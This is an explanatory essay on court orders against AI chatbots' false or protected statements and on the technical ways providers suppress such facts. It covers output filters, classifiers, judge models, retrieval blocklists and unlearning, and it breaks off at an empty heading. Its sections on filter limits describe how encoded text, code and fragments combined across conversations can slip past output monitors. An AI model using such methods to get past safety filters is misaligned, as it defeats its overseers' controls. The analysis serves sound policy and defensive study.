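In paragraph 83 of the judgment, the Munich court accepted that the overviews varied and that the disputed ones were not appearing, "at least currently". It still found a risk of repetition, because Google had not signed an undertaking and because, even by Google's own account, nobody could safely rule out that its algorithms would produce the same claims again.

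This second reason is awkward for any provider of a language model, because providers often defend themselves by saying that they cannot predict each answer. A company that cannot predict what its model will write cannot promise a court that a false claim will not return. The court left open what would happen if a provider could prove that a claim would never return. It did not have to decide this, because the missing undertaking would normally have been enough by itself.

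Signing an undertaking is also risky, because the provider promises to pay if its chatbot repeats the claim. A provider whose chatbot still made the claim occasionally would expect to pay.

Aesthetify had done more than Google to prevent its chatbot from repeating the disputed statements. After the consumer association's warning letter in April 2025, it switched the chatbot off. It then added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained "Facharzt", the German for a medical specialist, and a filter to keep that word out of the answers. According to the judgment, the chatbot could no longer make those statements. Aesthetify called the original answers a regrettable technical mistake but did not sign an undertaking, and the Hamm court granted the injunction.

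The filter, which kept the chatbot from using the word "Facharzt" (medical specialist), was broader than the injunction. Aesthetify's website had at some point advertised that several of its current or former doctors were specialists, and the chatbot could not easily tell a patient so without that word. The injunction forbids calling the two managers specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery only until they complete the training, so if one of them qualified, the filter would block a true and lawful answer.

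Google's new overview used a correction instead of a filter, but a correction works only for false claims. Suppose a court has ordered a chatbot not to mention that a pharmacist named Anna Berg was convicted in 2009. If the chatbot tells users not to confuse the novelist Anna Berg with the convicted pharmacist, it protects the novelist but breaches the order.

### How far a ban extends

The Munich court banned the listed claims "as shown below" and attached pictures of the overviews. The Hamburg court quoted the whole Grok post and underlined the words it forbade. If German courts read such orders literally, an AI company would rarely breach them, because its language model seldom writes the same paragraph twice.

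Under the German *Kerntheorie* ("core theory"), an injunction also covers statements that express the core of the prohibited claim in different words. If an overview claimed that the Munich publisher tricks people into paying for magazines they never ordered, Google would probably breach the ban on the "subscription trap" claim, even though the wording is different. Banning a claim that the publisher evades taxes would require a new case, because the court has never examined that claim.

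Many answers will neither clearly violate an order nor clearly comply with it. A chatbot might write that some customers have complained of unexpected invoices, which could be an accurate report of the reviews or a politer version of the banned accusation. Lawyers could argue for months over which it is, but an output filter would have to allow or block the answer before the user saw it.

The Campact order raises a similar question about where a claim appears. The news report *LG Hamburg*, from heise online, says xAI must now ensure that its AI no longer makes the false claim, but the order itself refers to one post on Grok's public account, in reply to one user. Under the core theory, a new post with the same claim would very likely breach the order. It is less certain that repeating the claim in a private conversation would, because the court held xAI responsible for what the company presented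 on that account.

Judges also look at the whole answer. In September 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court heard a complaint from a group of doctors about an AI Overview on penis enlargement. They argued in effect, under competition law, that a dominant search engine was obstructing them with wrong information. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains that such errors can count as an obstacle to competition. But the doctors lost because the judges found the summary "ultimately not false" when read in full, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*. A filter that checks one sentence at a time could therefore block one that is lawful in context.

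A court cannot forbid every conclusion a reader might draw. The Munich publishers also asked the court to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court refused in paragraph 91 because neither overview contained this claim. At most, readers might form that opinion themselves, and free speech protects a text that merely invites an opinion. An implied claim can be unlawful only if it is factual and readers cannot avoid drawing it from the text. Otherwise, the judges explained, speakers would have to anticipate and reject every possible inference.

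Under this rule, a chatbot could obey the order about Anna Berg and bribes and still lead some readers to suspect bribery. For example, it might truthfully mention her conviction, her expensive house and her friendship with a drug company's salesman. That answer would breach the order only if the text left readers no other conclusion.

The Court of Justice of the European Union set a rule for reworded posts on social networks in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019). An Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove a post that called her a corrupt traitor, along with other posts to the same effect. The judges held that, although the EU bans general filtering orders, a court may order a hosting company to remove identical posts, whoever wrote them. It may also order the removal of equivalent posts if their message is essentially unchanged and the order specifies what to look for,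 such as the person's name. The order must let the company find equivalent posts with automated tools, without having to assess each one independently.

An order drafted this way might list Anna Berg's name, her profession and the accusation of bribery. Software could easily recognise the sentence "The pharmacist Anna Berg took bribes", but would have more trouble with a story about a drug firm that paid for Berg's holidays while she recommended its pills. A host might not have to catch that story, because someone would have to judge what it meant. The Munich court denied Google the protections for hosts because Google's own system had composed the text, so a chatbot provider might have to catch it. If other courts follow Munich, providers will have to obey the broader German core theory without the limit that helps Facebook.

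The injunction imposes a duty of result, but German courts impose these fines only on a defendant who was at fault, which includes being careless. The Constitutional Court established this requirement in 1966, and the Hamm court expressly threatened a fine for each "culpable" breach. A provider that installed a sensible filter, tested it and reacted quickly to complaints could therefore argue that it should not be fined for the rare answer that got through. How much care a court would expect from the provider of a language model is still an open question.

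### True facts and protected names

These German injunctions all concern claims that the courts treated as false, or opinions based on such claims. It is hard to know how often courts have ordered AI companies to suppress true facts or protected names, partly because courts may keep such orders confidential. Such an order can also bind a provider without any ruling about AI, as with the English anonymity orders.

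Other disputes about AI output are only loosely related to this question. The privacy group noyb has complained to regulators about ChatGPT's false statements. A Munich court has ruled against OpenAI in a copyright case over song lyrics (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). An Amsterdam judge has banned Grok from generating nude images of people without their consent (PPC Land, *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images*, 2026).

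The Munich judgment states the general German rule that people must usually put up with true statements about themselves, even harmful ones, but not with false ones. The rule has exceptions for old crimes. In 2019 the Constitutional Court ruled in favour of a man convicted of murder in 1982 who did not want a search for his name to lead to old reports in a news magazine's online archive. Anna Berg might rely on that decision, but a court would have to weigh her interests against the public's, as Mr Justice Warby did for NT1 and NT2.

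If Berg won, the methods that help with false claims would be of little use. The Munich court expected Google to check an overview against its sources, and a sentence about her conviction would pass that check because the 2009 newspaper report supports it.

### Why American claimants ask for money

An American court could hardly have issued the Munich order. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and judges presume that an order forbidding speech in advance, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. They are least willing to grant one before trial, as a temporary injunction based on sworn statements.

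Whether a court can forbid someone to repeat a statement found defamatory at trial depends partly on the state. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), the California Supreme Court allowed such an injunction. In *Kinney v. Barnes* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court held that a judge may order someone to delete a defamatory post but may not forbid them to make the same statement again, because a small change of wording or circumstances could make the new statement lawful. A Texas court could therefore perhaps make an AI provider delete a stored conversation, but an order about a chatbot's future answers would face the same objection, since each answer is a new statement.

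True statements have even stronger protection. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the US Supreme Court overturned damages against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name, which it had lawfully obtained from a police report. An order to suppress Anna Berg's conviction would have little chance in a US court.

All this assumes that a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide said she was not prepared to decide at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The Munich judges gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the opinion in the overview came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

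American claimants have therefore mostly sought damages. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT generated a claim that a gun rights group had accused him of embezzling its money. A journalist had asked for a summary of a lawsuit that did not involve Walters, and soon realised that the answer was wrong. In May 2025 a state judge ruled for OpenAI. She found that Walters had suffered no damage and that a reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about its limits. She also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent simply because it had released a system that sometimes makes mistakes.

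OpenAI's warnings helped it in Georgia, but Google's argument about sceptical users failed in Munich. The Munich judges found nothing in the overview that told readers it might be unreliable, and German courts can grant an injunction without finding negligence.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. He was suing other companies. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading such claims, and it has estimated its losses at more than $100 million. If it can prove those losses, it will avoid one of the weaknesses in Walters's case.

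Damages can push a provider to suppress a claim without a court order, but they leave the company to decide what to suppress and how. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. He had complained to Meta long before suing, and the company had tried to stop the answers. When the lawsuit became public, Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, apologised and admitted that the fix had not dealt with the underlying problem. Meta settled in August, and Starbuck sued Google over other false claims two months later.

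## Filtering what the model says

A filter can be a list of banned words, a small program trained on examples, or a second language model that reads each answer. Aesthetify's filter looked for one German word, and many providers that need to suppress a statement quickly will start with something similar. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) classes filters as "surface-level mitigations" because whatever the model learned about a person stays in it.

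### A list of banned strings

The simplest filter checks each answer for strings (exact sequences of characters) on a list. If it finds one, it blocks the answer or replaces it with a standard message. The check takes almost no computation and adds no noticeable delay, even if the list is very long.

Choosing which string to block is hard. Listing "Anna Berg" also blocks text about the novelist of the same name, while listing "Anna Berg was convicted" blocks very little, because the model can write "Berg's 2009 conviction" or say that the pharmacist was sentenced. A rule that requires both her name and the word "convicted" would catch more, but it would also block a summary of an Anna Berg novel in which a character is convicted, and it would miss the same fact written in Finnish.

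### The names ChatGPT would not say

OpenAI used a list of this kind in ChatGPT, and the public found out when somebody asked on Reddit in November 2024 why the name David Mayer broke the chatbot. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, anyone who typed the name got the message "I'm unable to produce a response", and the chat ended. The names of two American law professors had the same effect. Users soon had a list of six people, and Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* looked for the reasons:

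- **Brian Hood**, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT claimed he had gone to prison for bribery. He was actually the whistleblower in the case. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within his 28-day deadline, and his name was probably the first on the list.
- **Jonathan Turley**, a law professor, wrote in April 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against him and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist.
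- **Jonathan Zittrain**, a Harvard law professor, had never complained. OpenAI apparently checked what ChatGPT wrote about a few professors in about 2023, found fabrications about him and added his name.
- **Guido Scorza**, an Italian data protection regulator, had publicised his own request under the GDPR.
- **David Mayer** could be any of a great many people. One candidate is a theatre historian whom terrorist watch lists had confused with a Chechen militant. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it had lifted the block by 3 December.
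- **David Faber** is unexplained, although Techdirt suggested that he too might have made a GDPR request.

Techdirt objected that Ars Technica's headline presented what was mostly speculation as knowledge. The best evidence came two weeks later from Zittrain, who had asked OpenAI. In his essay, reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025), he reports that OpenAI said it treated only a tiny number of names this way, either because of privacy requests or because the model kept making things up about the person. OpenAI would not discuss anyone else's case. No court order is known to have led OpenAI to filter any of the six names. Ars Technica also found that ChatGPT would still write the name of Mark Walters, who was suing OpenAI at the time, so a lawsuit did not guarantee that a name would be filtered.

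Zittrain thought the filter was separate from the model and acted at the last step, because ChatGPT sometimes stopped in the middle of a word. His name got through if it included his middle initial. When he asked who had founded the Berkman Klein Center, ChatGPT named two of his colleagues and left him out. When he pressed it, it started to answer but broke off.

The filter could not distinguish between people with the same name. In an example from Ars Technica, a teacher with a student named David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort her class list. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that an image with the name in barely legible type could end someone else's chat. A website could perhaps also have kept ChatGPT from reading its pages by including a banned name.

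The filter covered only the consumer app. OpenAI also sells access to its models through a programming interface (API) that other companies use to build their own products. Willison (2024) noted in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that the API was "entirely unaffected". Filtering only the app may have been enough for a company trying to avoid a dispute with Brian Hood, but it would leave a serious gap under an anonymity order, because any chatbot built on the API could still print the protected name.

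OpenAI told Zittrain that a more refined tool was on its to-do list. In April 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked ChatGPT who Jonathan Turley was and still got the error message. Nobody seems to have published a test since then, so it is unclear whether any of the names still stops ChatGPT as of December 2026.

### A classifier trained on examples

A classifier is a program that sorts texts, trained on examples that people or other models have labelled. To build one for the order about Berg's conviction, engineers might collect several thousand answers. Some would state the conviction in many wordings, and others would be harmless, including plenty about the novelist. The trained classifier gives each new answer a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to state the conviction. The service blocks any answer that scores above a threshold chosen by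 the provider.

Anthropic screens the prompts and answers of its chatbot, Claude, with classifiers trained on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden content. According to *Exstill* (2026), the answer classifier updates its score after every token (a word or piece of a word) and halts the answer if the score crosses a threshold. In tests, an early version cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to get around Claude's rules from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 per cent more computation. Anthropic has since reported that its system adds about 1 per cent to computation and, over one month, refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries.

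A provider could not expect such a low error rate for Anna Berg. Most harmless questions to Claude have nothing to do with anything forbidden, so a classifier can hardly get them wrong, but every answer that mentions Berg is close to the forbidden subject. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) tested classifiers on 238 alarmingly worded but lawful questions, such as whether posting radical slogans abroad is a crime under a particular article of the criminal code. One classifier wrongly flagged 85 of them and another flagged 215. Neither was trained for the task, so a tuned classifier should do better, but a provider would still have to worry about the same mistake with a question about pharmacists and criminal records.

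Filters also make mistakes with names. OpenAI's Privacy Filter finds and masks personal details in text. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), it can miss uncommon names, initials and regional naming conventions, and it can mask public entities when the context is ambiguous. A classifier with these weaknesses might let "A. Berg" through and block a company called Berg.

*RealGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that judges a request in about 57 milliseconds. Its F1 score, which combines the share of forbidden texts that a filter catches with the share of its blocks that are correct, is 82.8 out of 100. Preparing a classifier for each new order is much slower. PPT's anonymity lasted about five weeks, and engineers would have spent some of that time writing examples, each containing the name the court wanted to protect.

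### A second model as judge

A provider can avoid the retraining by giving a second language model the terms of the order in plain language, along with the user's question and the proposed answer. The second model judges whether the answer complies and, if asked, gives its reasons. For each new order, the provider then only has to write a new paragraph of instructions.

The instructions in *Cortex* (2026) show what such a paragraph might contain, although in that paper the model checks its own answers. They list restricted people with their professions and aliases, such as "Oracle of Omaha" for Warren Buffett, and tell the model not to give any name, fact or identifying hint. The entry for Berg would say that the order concerns the pharmacist and that answers about the novelist are allowed. A provider with thousands of orders could not show the judge model all of them for every answer, but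 it could use a string list to find the orders that match names in the answer and show the judge model only those.

Models can apply rules that they are first given after deployment. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a fairly small model that scored 88.2 on a test of such rules, compared with 88.8 for a much larger model. Those rules were general policies, and a single fact about one person may well be easier to recognise.

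The judge adds more delay than a classifier. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) measured delays of 1.5 to 5.9 seconds per prompt for several commercial models, with F1 scores of 84 to 87. The test covered detecting attempts to manipulate a chatbot, and newer models exist, but a user would notice even a two-second delay. More reasoning does not always improve the verdict. In the RealGuard comparison, a model of the same size that wrote out its reasoning took 792 milliseconds and scored slightly lower, at 81.0.

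*Exstill* explains that OpenAI reduces the delay by having fast classifiers decide which content its slower reasoning model should examine. OpenAI sometimes lets the service continue while that check runs. Zittrain compared a similar arrangement to an airport that lets everyone in and scatters metal detectors around the food court. Checking this late may be tolerable for many company rules, but an order against disclosure is broken once the user reads about Berg's conviction, even if the text disappears three seconds later.

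A judge also needs instructions on how much the order covers. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a study of privacy in conversations with AI agents, tested two versions of a filter on messages from simulated users. The "direct" version forbade stating or confirming certain personal details in any wording. The "strict" version also forbade anything that would help a careful reader narrow them down. The direct version resembles the German rule on implied claims, under which a text that merely invites a suspicion is usually lawful. An anonymity order may need something closer to the strict version, because "the only pharmacist on the island" can identify a woman as surely as her name. But almost any biographical detail narrows the possibilities a little, so a judge applying the strict version will withhold far more.

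### How many answers leak and how many disappear

Suppose a chatbot writes a million answers that mention Anna Berg, and 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, contain the target fact. A filter catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the other 990,000. It lets through 500 forbidden answers and blocks 19,800 lawful ones. Despite the seemingly low error rates, about two in every three blocked answers are lawful, because lawful answers are 99 times as common as forbidden ones.

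Benchmark scores can hide this. On a test in which half of the answers state the fact, this filter would have an F1 score of 96, well above the RealGuard classifier's 82.8, but on the million answers about Berg it would score 48.

The provider can raise the filter's threshold so that it blocks fewer lawful answers, but more forbidden ones will get through. It can also keep the threshold and have a second model recheck whatever the filter blocks. The error rates in this table are invented, but the arithmetic would work the same way with real ones.

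| Filter | Forbidden answers caught | Lawful answers blocked | Leaks | Lawful answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block every answer with her name | 100% | 100% | 0 | 990,000 |
| Low threshold | 99% | 10% | 100 | 99,000 |
| Original filter | 95% | 2% | 500 | 19,800 |
| High threshold | 80% | 0.2% | 2,000 | 1,980 |
| Original filter, then a second model that releases 90% of the lawful answers and 3% of the forbidden ones | 92.15% | 0.2% | 785 | 1,980 |

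The high threshold and the second model withhold the same number of lawful answers, but the second model lets through fewer than half as many forbidden ones. It also checks only the 29,300 answers that the first filter stopped, so the other 970,700 reach readers without the extra delay.

Engineers cannot say which row is right. A leak may lead to a fine, while a reader who never learns that the novelist has a new book out is unlikely to sue, so a cautious provider will tend to choose a row near the top. But a provider that loses customers by over-blocking has a reason not to. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter for AI agents in commercial use and reports rejecting some smaller models for blocking too many harmless requests, even though they were better at stopping certain attacks.

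### What no filter can decide

Better classifiers and judges would reduce both kinds of error, but for mathematical reasons no filter can eliminate them. Software can always determine whether a text contains a given pattern of characters, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that it cannot always determine whether a text conveys a forbidden meaning.

The first concerns programs. A chatbot can write computer code that prints Berg's conviction only when someone runs it. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, implies that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a certain way. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers do not have, so the researchers concede that it does not strictly apply. They point out that checking what a program does is still hard in practice, a difficulty that makers of virus scanners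 also face.

The second part applies to texts of limited length. If a user and a model share a code that turns forbidden texts into innocent-looking ones, the encoded texts still convey the forbidden meaning to the user, so a filter for meaning ought to block them. But any permitted text could stand for a forbidden one under some code. A filter without access to the user's code cannot rule this out for any text, so it must block everything or allow everything.

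This proof assumes that the user has arranged to use a code, that the model can apply it reliably, and that the filter sees only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the proof would not cover a filter that also reads the question, like the judge described earlier. They expect such a filter to run into the problem with programs, however. They also show that a user can collect harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them, which no check on individual answers will reliably detect.

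Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to reach a related result in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their proof relies on puzzles that take a known amount of computation to open. A powerful model can open one and follow the instructions inside, but a filter that has to use much less computation than the model cannot read them. If such puzzles exist, then for some models no efficient filter can distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones. The researchers admit that the models in their proof behave in a contrived way, but defend the result as a warning because attacks on cryptography that once looked artificial have later worked in practice.

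The theorems have little bearing on a user who asks what the pharmacist Anna Berg is known for. The user isn't using a code or a puzzle, and the answer either plainly states the conviction or does not. Ball and colleagues note that filtering answers is trivial when it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful. For ordinary users, the measured error rates matter far more than the theorems, and all 500 leaks in the example would go to people who were not trying to trick anyone.

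The theorems matter to a court deciding what to demand, because a provider that relies on a filter for meaning cannot guarantee that a determined user will never extract the fact. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a security problem, where engineers expect some attacks to succeed and limit the damage by controlling access and monitoring users. A court could require such measures and check whether the provider had taken them.

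### When the block gives the secret away

Zittrain's students had noticed the block on his name at least a year before it became news, and hardly anyone cared. After a post about David Mayer spread, 404 Media counted five threads about him on a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. In many of them, users speculated about David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family. A user on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name*, blamed the vague error message for a "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

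A commenter in another discussion, *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, called this the "redactor's dilemma". The commenter argued that OpenAI had effectively confirmed a right-to-be-forgotten request by admitting that it had a tool to hide names and then declining to say whether such a request was the reason. This overstated the evidence, because OpenAI also blocked names to stop hallucinations. Still, a reader who sees the chatbot stop at one name and no other learns that someone put that name on a list.

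Under an anonymity order, that can be enough to identify the person. The press described PPT as a famous man. If his name had been on a list like OpenAI's in October 2026, anyone with a few suspects in mind could have typed in their names until one ended the chat. A filter that reacts only when an answer connects the name with the allegations would be harder to exploit, but comparing the replies about each suspect might still identify him, much as comparing searches exposed delisting requests.

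The point at which a filter stops an answer can reveal the suppressed fact. If the service displays an answer as the model writes it, the filter may act only after the user has read "In 2009 the pharmacist Anna Berg was conv". Withholding the whole answer until the check is complete prevents this, but the user waits longer.

The provider could instead have the model rewrite a blocked answer, as *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* did with its simulated users. The reader would then get an ordinary paragraph about Berg's pharmacy rather than an error message. The instructions in *Cortex* use a fixed reply, "I don't have information about that person", which would be believable, though untrue, for a little-known pharmacist but is absurd for Stephen King, who is on the paper's list. Under a superinjunction like the one about the Afghan dataset, the rewritten answer would also have to arrive at the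 normal speed, because a delay could suggest that something had been removed.

Zittrain argues that AI companies should disclose how they shape their chatbots' answers, and that someone independent should keep a record. A provider could publish the number of names it filters without listing them, although even that number might reveal something if it rose on the day of a private court hearing.

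## Controlling what the model reads

An output filter has to recognise a forbidden statement after the model has written it. When a chatbot looks things up before answering, the provider can act earlier and keep the model from reading the 2009 newspaper report about Anna Berg. This is the measure closest to delisting, because the provider can add the report's web address to a blocklist.

### From a question to an answer

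Suppose a user asks what the pharmacist Anna Berg is known for. Software, often the language model itself, turns the question into a search query such as "Anna Berg pharmacist". If the user then asks "Has she ever been in trouble?", the software has to replace "she" with Berg's name, because the search would otherwise find nothing useful.

The search engine looks up the query in an index, which lists the documents that contain each word and the word's positions in them (Vilella and Ruffo, 2025, *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten*). The engine then ranks the documents. A widely used formula called BM25 gives a document a higher score if it repeats the query's words, particularly words that few other documents contain, and a lower score if it is long. Many systems also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so a query about "chemists with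 a criminal record" can find a report that uses the words "pharmacist" and "convicted" instead.

The service pastes the best passages, usually a few paragraphs each, into the prompt next to the question, and the model writes its answer from the combined text. If a passage describes Berg's trial, the model is very likely to mention her conviction.

### Where an order can act

The provider can keep a list that pairs names with web addresses. When a user asks about Anna Berg, the software discards the 2009 report before the model receives it, but the report remains available for a question about the history of pharmacy regulation. For the bribery order, the provider can list a blog post that makes the accusation without affecting pages about the novelist. As with delisting, a copy of the report at another address still reaches the model until someone lists that address too.

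If the report covers six trials and gives Berg two paragraphs, the provider can remove those paragraphs and keep the rest. Finding what to remove takes a classifier or a second model, which will make the same kinds of mistakes as it would in an output filter. But the provider can check pages in its own index overnight, so it can use a slow, careful model. It doesn't have time for that when the chatbot fetches a page while the user waits.

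Removing a passage once may not be enough to suppress a fact. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) traces how a document is turned into passages, embeddings, index entries and stored answers. Any of these can still contain the fact after someone deletes the original, and an old backup can restore it.

A search engine that puts an AI summary above its results can also withhold the summary for certain queries. The Munich judges thought people could manage without AI Overviews. If Google has already delisted the report, withholding the overview for "Anna Berg" would satisfy most of what the conviction order still requires, and would also prevent the overview from accusing her of taking bribes. The novelist would lose her overview too, but her own pages would still come up and might gain readers. PPC Land cites research on 300,000 search terms in which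 top-ranking pages got 34.5 per cent fewer clicks when an AI Overview appeared.

Rewording is a problem here too. In January 2026 Google stopped showing overviews for some questions about liver tests after the Guardian reported that the answers were misleading, but slightly different questions still produced overviews. A chatbot can hardly use this method, because without its answer the user gets nothing.

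The provider can also add a page for the model to read. This suits false claims, because the model can use the accurate text instead, but it doesn't suit the conviction order, because the conviction is true. ChatGPT stopped repeating an invented murder story about the Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen once it began to search the web for people's names. A correction about Berg should probably be a short, accurate biography that doesn't mention bribes. A sentence such as "No court has found that Anna Berg took bribes" would prompt the model to raise the subject with readers who had never heard of it.

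### Where the likeness to delisting ends

*What Should LLMs Forget? (2025)* points out that search engines refer to outside documents without absorbing their content. A language model that learned about Berg's conviction during training can mention it even when the search finds nothing.

Xu and colleagues describe a test with a small medical model that could search a memory of 2,000 entries. Researchers deleted the target entries and also adjusted the model's weights. Searches no longer found the deleted entries, but the model still answered 73 per cent of the 100 target questions correctly. A good medical model can answer many such questions from general knowledge, so the figure probably overstates how much of the deleted entries remained. But nobody can work out from general knowledge that a particular pharmacist has a conviction, so if a chatbot mentions Berg's conviction without having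 been given a page to read, it almost certainly learned of it in training.

A provider can tell the model to write about people using only the pages it has just received. This should help, but models do not reliably keep to their sources. In Oumi's analysis of AI Overviews, more than half of the correct answers were not supported by the pages they linked to.

Dropping pages also doesn't stop a model from wrongly combining the ones it still reads. The law firm's article behind the Munich overviews never mentioned the publishers, so Google had no reason to put it on a list of pages to drop before the first complaint. Google could instead have required every passage to mention the company in the query, which would have excluded the article. The same rule would not protect the novelist Anna Berg, because a report about the pharmacist also contains that name.

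Retrieval controls also do nothing when a user pastes in the 2009 report and asks for a summary. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as a leak only if it contains information that a reader could not infer from the question. By that definition the summary is not a leak, but an order that forbids any statement linking Berg to the crime has no obvious exception for summaries.

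### Whether a delisting reaches the AI answer

Google's *Right to be forgotten overview* does not make clear whether a delisting also covers the AI answer at the top of the results page, though someone who has won one will expect it to. It commits Google to restricting a delisted web address on "all Google Search services" for users who seem to be in the requester's country, but it does not mention AI Overviews, Google's chatbot-style AI Mode or Gemini.

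If an AI Overview counts as a Search service, this wording should keep the delisted address out of the overview's links. It does not clearly cover a sentence the model wrote after reading the page, let alone one it wrote from training. Companies usually cannot use the procedure, because data protection law protects individuals. LG München I explained that the Munich publishers had to rely on German reputation law for this reason.

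AI companies also document controls for publishers. Google lets a website mark text with a "nosnippet" tag to keep it out of AI Overviews. Microsoft announced in 2023 that pages with a "noarchive" tag would stay out of Bing Chat's answers, and OpenAI lets websites block the program that collects pages for ChatGPT's search. The newspaper could use these controls on the 2009 report and still leave it online for readers, but an order against Google does not oblige the newspaper to do so. For the people in the stories, OpenAI has at least sometimes answered a privacy request by filtering the name entirely, which goes much further than delisting.

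A chatbot may buy its search results from a company whose search engine hides pages according to where the query comes from. If a server in Virginia sends the query for a user in Helsinki, the search engine may return a page it would have hidden if she had searched directly.

### Agents that do their own searching

An agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, for example by opening web pages and following links. An employer might ask one to check a job applicant called Anna Berg. The agent could go directly to the newspaper's archive, which delisting doesn't affect. It could also find the report without using her name, by searching for "pharmacist convicted 2009" and the name of her town.

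The provider therefore has to apply the rule to the whole task and check every page the agent opens, whatever query led there. It can do this when the agent's browser runs on the provider's computers. The provider still needs a way to recognise that a task concerns Berg when the employer describes her only as the new pharmacist on Church Street. Google lets people request delisting for a nickname if they explain how it is connected to them, but nobody can list every description in advance.

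Agents also keep notes on earlier work. In an audit reported by Xu and colleagues, researchers planted made-up secrets in 50 chat histories, deleted the original messages and then tried to extract the secrets. About a fifth were still recoverable when the system had also saved summaries of key facts. Writing new summaries roughly halved that figure, and deleting the summaries along with the messages brought it to zero. If Berg's order arrives after an agent has looked her up, the provider has to search the agent's notes as well as its list of pages.

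### Instructions not to tell

A provider can instead leave the search alone and tell the model what to withhold. In *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) stored these instructions as notes among the documents that the chatbot searches, so that every prompt didn't have to include all of them. The first part of each note describes a forbidden subject in detail, so that the search finds the note when a user asks about the subject. The second part tells the model to keep the subject confidential and gives this instruction the highest priority.

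They tested the notes on 100 subjects from Wikipedia, with five questions about each, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers revealed the subject. With the notes, GPT-4o avoided revealing the subject 99.2 per cent of the time, and the much smaller Llama-2-7b did so 99.8 per cent of the time. Gradient ascent, an early unlearning method that trains a model to make its original answers less likely, succeeded only 35.9 per cent of the time on Llama. When the questions were reworded, Llama's score fell to 97.1 per cent with the notes and 28.6 per cent with gradient ascent. Preparing notes for five subjects took 63 seconds, compared with 4,752 seconds for gradient ascent.

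This comparison makes the notes look better than they are. Gradient ascent used five sample questions on each subject, none of which appeared in the test, while a note covered the entire subject. A flat refusal also counted as success. The note on Harry Potter prohibits any content related to him, and a similar note on Berg would stop the chatbot from giving her pharmacy's opening hours. Her order requires the chatbot to answer questions about her while leaving out one fact, and success at refusing whole subjects is weak evidence that it could do this.

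Kim and colleagues had far less success with instructions. They gave Zephyr-7B, a small model from 2023, multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Telling it to avoid the information reduced its accuracy only from 62.5 to 52.6 per cent, and its score on a general knowledge test fell by about as much, from 54.6 to 44.3. An unlearning method called RMU, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the forbidden subject, cut the biology score to 1.9 per cent and did less damage to general knowledge. That biology score is well below the 25 per cent or so expected from random guessing, because only 7.5 per cent of the RMU model's replies named any of the available options. An instruction about Berg would probably work better than these figures suggest, because it would cover one conviction rather than a whole field of biology, and newer models follow instructions better than Zephyr.

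Two less direct methods work through the model's input. One shows the model a false answer to the forbidden question among correct answers to other questions. The other adds a soft prompt, a set of numbers learned in training that steers the model but that people can't read. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested both on invented authors, scoring from 0 to 1 how closely a model resembles one that never saw the information. With two authors to forget, the false answers scored 0.41 and the soft prompts 0.27. With 20 authors, both fell below 0.01, while three of the four methods that changed the weights stayed above 0.9 on ordinary questions. Part of the drop may come from the score, a statistical test that detects small differences more easily when there are more questions. False answers would also be a strange way to obey a court, because the provider would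 be giving its chatbot false information about Berg's past.

None of these methods changes what the model learned in training. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models (2026)* describes the information as "not truly removed". *Unlearning in LLMs (2026)* lists efficiency and reversibility as the methods' advantages.

### The secret inside the instruction

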